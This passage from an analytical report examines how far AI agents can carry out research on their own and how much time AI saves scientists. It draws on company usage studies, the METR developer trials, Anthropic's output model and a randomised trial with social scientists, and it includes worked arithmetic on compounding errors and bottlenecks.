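Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. If a task takes a newcomer four hours and an insider one, METR would call it a four-hour task, while an estimate based on OpenAI's own staff might put it at one hour. Some real tasks may also be impossible, for example because the agent lacks the necessary data. Naam's critics have raised this objection, which matters a great deal when the horizon is set at 80% success. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85). The shorter horizons are still the better guide for deciding whether to delegate, because real work includes missing data and unclear instructions.

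### Evidence from AI companies

OpenAI's rates come from one company and one field. Its researchers work mostly in code, and many of their experiments give results within hours. They also know the agents well and can spend heavily on them. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A biology laboratory has less computing, slower feedback and more steps that no agent can perform, so it shouldn't expect the same rates.

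Naam's analysis of Google's data suggests that OpenAI is not unusual among AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead estimates how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Research can speed up this much while people still direct every project, so the estimate doesn't measure how often AI succeeds unaided. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

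### Ten steps in a row

A success rate for one task doesn't carry over to a project made of many tasks. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must be right, and each independently has a 95% chance of success. The whole project then succeeds with probability

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, the project succeeds 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the time. Cutting the error rate of each step from 5% to 1% therefore reduces failed projects from about four in ten to one in ten. If the error rate stays at 5% but the agent or a person catches and repairs half of the errors before the next step, each step ends up right 97.5% of the time, and the project succeeds 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, of the time.

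These figures assume that steps fail independently, but often they don't. One misunderstanding can cause errors in several steps, which concentrates the errors in fewer projects and leaves more projects without any. If all the steps in a project succeeded or failed together, a 95% chance of success per step would give a 95% chance for the whole project. The success rate can also be lower than these figures if later steps are harder, for example because the agent's notes have grown long and left out details.

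Agents can also notice an error late and go back. The search agent MiroThinker, for example, answered most of the questions on one benchmark despite tool-use errors in most of its steps. Multiplying its per-step success rates would have predicted almost total failure. But agents can recover this way only from errors they can see, such as an empty page.

Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent either. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. With METR's pattern, and a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed third, six attempts would produce a success on only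 about 66% of tasks. A second or third try is worthwhile, but after several failures it makes more sense to change the instructions, the tools or the model.

A check can fail in the same way. The 78% figure assumes that the checker catches half of the errors, which is optimistic if it is another copy of the same model.

### What a claim of autonomy should state

A claim that an agent did research autonomously should come with details of who set the task, how many runs were tried, what help people gave, who or what checked the result, and what the work cost. The number of runs is easy to leave out, but it can change what a success means. An agent that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰), so reporting only that success would make an agent that usually fails look capable.

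Here are the five facts for two of the strongest claims from 2026:

| Fact | OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task | Researchers, who chose what to delegate | OpenAI staff |
| Runs tried | Many delegated tasks, with one combined rate | One large effort, with other groups of agents on other problems |
| Help given | None in the successes counted | Staff moved agents and passed findings between groups, but supplied no mathematical ideas |
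| Who checked | An AI classifier | Lean, with experts to confirm the formal statement |
| Cost | $2,400 a day for the median researcher's agents | Several million dollars, by OpenAI's estimate |

The $2,400 covers everything a researcher's agents did in a day, so it doesn't give the cost of a finished task, which has to include failed attempts. If each attempt costs $50 and 46% succeed, a success costs about $109 on average. Someone also has to spend time finding out which attempts failed.

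## How much time scientists save and what still limits them

Most scientists use AI for parts of their work rather than handing a whole project to an agent, so their gains depend on how much time it saves on those parts and whether the rest of the work becomes a bottleneck. In autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists use its products, and scientists told Google and OpenAI that AI saves them a lot of time. But in a randomised trial published in December, social scientists with access to a coding agent started more projects but did not clearly finish more papers.

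### Three companies study their own users

Liao and colleagues analysed research messages that scientists sent to ChatGPT. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, used classifiers to pick out scientific work from a general sample of interactions with Google's Gemini models. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers research sessions on personal plans in August and September.

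| Study | Usage data | Survey | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November) | More than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 participants | Three researchers with ties to OpenAI |
| Google (September) | 15 million interactions, before filtering | More than 600 scientists | Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech |
| Anthropic (November) | 128,914 sessions in Claude and 78,135 in Claude Code | 528 researchers | Anthropic |

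Each company has usage data only for its own product, so a scientist who drafts papers in ChatGPT and analyses data in Claude Code appears as a writer in one dataset and a programmer in the other.

OpenAI and Anthropic had models sort the messages so that no person had to read unpublished research. This also means that nobody could check OpenAI's labels by hand, an objection reported in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (Xu, 2026). Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 artificial conversations with known labels. It identified the field correctly in 83% of them and the specific task in 69%, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026). Without the conversations that still contained the label's wording, the figure for tasks fell to 64%. Real conversations are probably messier, so the results for broad categories, such as data analysis, deserve more trust than those for single tasks.

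The people in these studies also tend to like AI. Everyone in OpenAI's sample had enrolled in a research plan, and Anthropic's survey respondents were mostly life and health scientists who already knew the tools. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI announced a lottery for the first 10,000 places after receiving applications for up to 65,000. OpenAI could use data it already has to compare the later work of winners and losers, which would remove most of the difference in enthusiasm because both groups wanted access.

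### What scientists use the models for

Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT, and writing and communication another 27%, according to Zhidongxi's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the OpenAI study. Anthropic went further and compared the use of its models with how researchers spend their time. It took the time estimates from SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks (and a different project from the retrieval benchmark of the same name). These are four of its eight categories:

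| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The researchers in Anthropic's survey rated ideas and data gathering as the two most important activities for new discoveries, but these are the two they use Claude for least, relative to the time each activity takes.

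Anthropic's explanation is that scientists use AI where it already works well. It had a language model compare pairs of research tasks and judge which one AI could do better, then used the results to give the tasks Elo-style ratings, as Co-Scientist does with ideas. The top-rated fifth of tasks, such as plotting data and running statistical tests, made up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Hardly anyone used Claude for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work.

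The ratings correlated strongly (0.78) with how well a task suits reinforcement learning, as expected given the models' success in mathematics and coding. But language models produced most of the study's main measures, including the SciNet task list, so part of the correlation may arise because models applied the same assumptions to both measures. The link between ratings and actual use is better evidence, because use depends on scientists' behaviour.

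Many scientists ask AI for ideas, even though these requests make up a small share of use. Liao and colleagues found that 68% of their sample used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, counting anyone who sent at least three such messages. People can ask for ideas occasionally while using most of their sessions for drafting and debugging. The share also differs by product. In Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench, ideas and hypotheses accounted for about 8% of sessions, roughly the share of research time that scientists spend on them, although its users may also do different work from users of other products.

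### From hours saved to research output

If AI removes a share f of the hours that a piece of research takes, output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Anthropic estimates that today's models could take over a median of 38% of research hours. If scientists saved all of that time, they would work 1.61 times as fast (1/0.62). If checking the AI's work took up a quarter of the saved time, the saving would drop to 28.5% of hours and the speedup to 1.40 times, reducing the gain in speed by about a third.

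The same formula makes scientists' reports easier to compare. Codreanu and colleagues' respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If they work 40 hours a week, the same work would take about 47 hours without AI, or 1.18 times as long. OpenAI's respondents estimated that work of the same quality would take about 1.9 times as long without AI, with estimates ranging from 2.83 times for research software to 1.35 times for administration.

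These two results are compatible if the factor of 1.9 applies to only about eight hours of the week, since 8 × 0.9 is 7.2 hours. The difference may therefore come mostly from what each survey asked. The smaller figure is better for planning a laboratory's workload because it covers the whole week.

### Anthropic's model of research output

Anthropic's model estimates how much more research the same budget could buy. It divides a project into tasks and weights each by the hours it takes. Survey respondents described AI's possible involvement in a task on five levels, from none to full automation, which the model converts to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the human hours. It then assigns each task a level based on the task's capability rating.

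Suppose a field spends half its research time on analysis, 30% on writing and 20% on fieldwork. If AI could take over half of the analysis and writing but none of the fieldwork, then

f = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40

The model also includes the cost of the AI. According to Xinzhiyuan's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an agent costs an assumed $30 an hour and a researcher $95. The agent needs 0.2 hours to replace an hour of human work, so $6 of computing replaces $95 of labour.

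Anthropic's estimates of f run from 27% to 52%, which would give factors of 1.37 and 2.08 if AI were free. The model's results for current capability are close to this:

| Field | Research output, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times |
| Anthropology | 1.36 times |
| Arts | 1.35 times |

These figures assume that everyone in a field uses AI wherever it can help, so they describe a potential gain that nobody has observed. The 38% saving also applies only to research time. SciNet puts teaching, peer review and other non-research work at 63.4% of researchers' time, which leaves about 14.6 hours of research in a 40-hour week. Saving 38% of those would free about five and a half hours, much less than Xinzhiyuan's estimate of nearly two days of a five-day week.

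In the most ambitious scenario, AI does all the non-physical work by itself, and output rises 15 to 16 times in fields such as statistics, mathematics and economics. That ceiling is the ratio of the two assumed prices, $95 to $6, or 15.8. If computing cost half as much, it would double to about 32, even though the AI would be no better at science. The estimate assumes full automation, so it is not evidence that full automation will happen.

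Biology, chemistry and materials science gain only a factor of three to four in this scenario, because people would still have to do the physical work, which takes up about 40% of research time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that this assumes no automated laboratories. Even three to four may be generous. If every result still needed the same hours at the bench, removing all the other work would give a gain of at most 1/0.4, or 2.5 times. The model presumably assumes that scientists can replace some bench work with more of the work that AI speeds up, for example by planning carefully enough to need fewer experiments. It is not yet clear whether they can, and this matters more for these fields than the price of computing.

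Both physical work and interpretation limit the gains. AI is weaker at interpretation, where a program cannot easily score the result. This is why the arts have the smallest current gain in the model, even though historians and artists do little physical work.

The model also doesn't fully account for equipment and materials. Suppose half of a chemistry project's budget pays for reagents and instruments, and each project still needs the same amount of both. If the other half became 1.41 times as productive, the whole budget would pay for only 1.17 times as many projects (1/(0.5/1.41 + 0.5)). The model also leaves out the quality of hypotheses, so testing a poor idea counts as much as testing a good one.

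### Developers who thought they were faster

Self-reports of saved time can be wrong even about whether AI saved any time. In early 2025, METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 of their own coding tasks. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

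That trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

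METR considers even these results unreliable because developers' reluctance to work without AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

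An 18% cut in time corresponds to a speedup factor of 1.22, well below the 2.83 that scientists reported to OpenAI for research software. Better models could explain part of the gap, and so could the type of programmer, since a scientist who codes occasionally may gain more than an expert who knows the project well. But the first METR trial is a good reason not to take the 2.83 literally. Xu quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who says that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

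### A randomised trial with social scientists

The best evidence on scientists themselves comes from Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), published on 7 December. The team recruited quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada. From 960 who did not regularly use coding agents, it randomly chose 400 to receive two months of free access to Claude Code. The other 560 served as the control group. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, gives these results after six months, alongside those for 248 researchers who had already adopted coding agents before the trial:

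| Outcome | Given access, compared with controls | Early adopters, compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | 14% more | 24% more |
| Papers submitted or posted | 3.5% more (from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more) | 27% more |
| Quality, scored by a model judge | About the same | 0.28 standard deviations higher |

Without the randomised groups, the early adopters' lead could have been credited entirely to the tools. It may partly reflect longer experience with them, but early adopters may also have been more productive to begin with. An earlier survey from the same project, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), found that users of coding agents posted about 75% more working papers than others in their discipline and career stage, though they submitted no more to journals. Twice as many researchers with typically male names used agents as those with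 typically female names, and use was higher at top universities, so users and non-users differed in more than their use of agents.

The trial leaves open whether coding agents help researchers finish papers. Six months is short in academic publishing, and some of the extra projects may become papers in 2027. Access also changed behaviour less than one might expect. At the end, 42% of the researchers given access used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the controls, and 14% of the controls were paying for the same plan themselves. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering access, which is probably smaller than the effect of using the agents. If access changed the work of only one researcher in ten, an average increase of 3.5% would mean an average of 35% more papers for those researchers. By the same arithmetic, the true effect on their output could be anything from a large decrease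 to more than a doubling.

Still, the result shows that giving researchers a coding agent does not quickly produce a very large amount of finished work. The result is also more credible because Anthropic had a commercial interest in a better one.

### Checking and testing as bottlenecks

If AI speeds up some stages of research but not others, we would expect scientists to start more work without finishing more. Software companies have more data on this than universities do. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all, using a sample of 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of changes for review. But the number of finished pieces of work did not clearly rise, and the estimates rule out a rise of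 more than 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the code, commented more and sent a larger share back for revision.

Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found that Microsoft engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more batches of code changes, so their extra code passed review. Savelieva cautions that counting merged changes doesn't measure the value they deliver. A company with enough reviewers may avoid a bottleneck in review, but using the agent then also takes up the reviewers' time.

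In OpenAI's survey, 45.4% of scientists named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, making it the most common one. Participants asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests, and after 38% of those about writing and communication. They did so more often when a request needed more expertise. These follow-ups are only a rough measure of checking, because scientists may ask for a revision after changing their minds, and the chat doesn't show whether they opened the cited papers or reran the code themselves.

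Testing a hypothesis can take months, compared with minutes for checking a citation. Codreanu and colleagues' respondents reported growing backlogs of untested hypotheses. If a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight, its backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses to 20, the laboratory can still test only eight, and the backlog grows by 12 a month. The extra hypotheses are useful only if they lead the laboratory to test a better eight, and models have so far been poor at telling good research ideas from bad ones.

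A laboratory with a backlog would gain more from another technician or a faster instrument than from more AI suggestions. If equipment is free, its staff could also spend the desk time that AI saves on lab work. The scientists in Google's survey put most of their saved time back into research.

### More papers and more discovery

Even if AI eventually increases the number of papers, it may not lead to more discoveries. Among the social scientists in Anthropic's earlier survey, 88% scored AI's effect on writing publishable papers above five on a ten-point scale, but 70% were more optimistic about that than about its effect on their field. Extra papers compete for the same readers and reviewers, and authors can use the saved time to produce more incremental work. Google's respondents also reported a tilt towards safer questions.

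Xu reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's sample already used AI to evaluate manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this. If the same few models help write and review papers, reviews are less likely to catch the mistakes those models tend to make.

OpenAI's most quoted finding, that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, is a forecast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated how long it would take with it. About half answered four to seven years, and 22% answered three years or less. Of the reasons they gave, 52% were about finishing research tasks faster and only 23% were about finding more promising questions. Most of the expected acceleration therefore depends on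 faster tasks leading to finished results, which the social scientists' trial has not yet shown.

None of the three usage studies follows an idea from a chat to a published result. Chris Liao, who led the OpenAI study, says it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers and what wider effect they have. To find out, researchers would have to record the source of their ideas at the start of each project, then wait long enough to see which results other scientists could reproduce and use.
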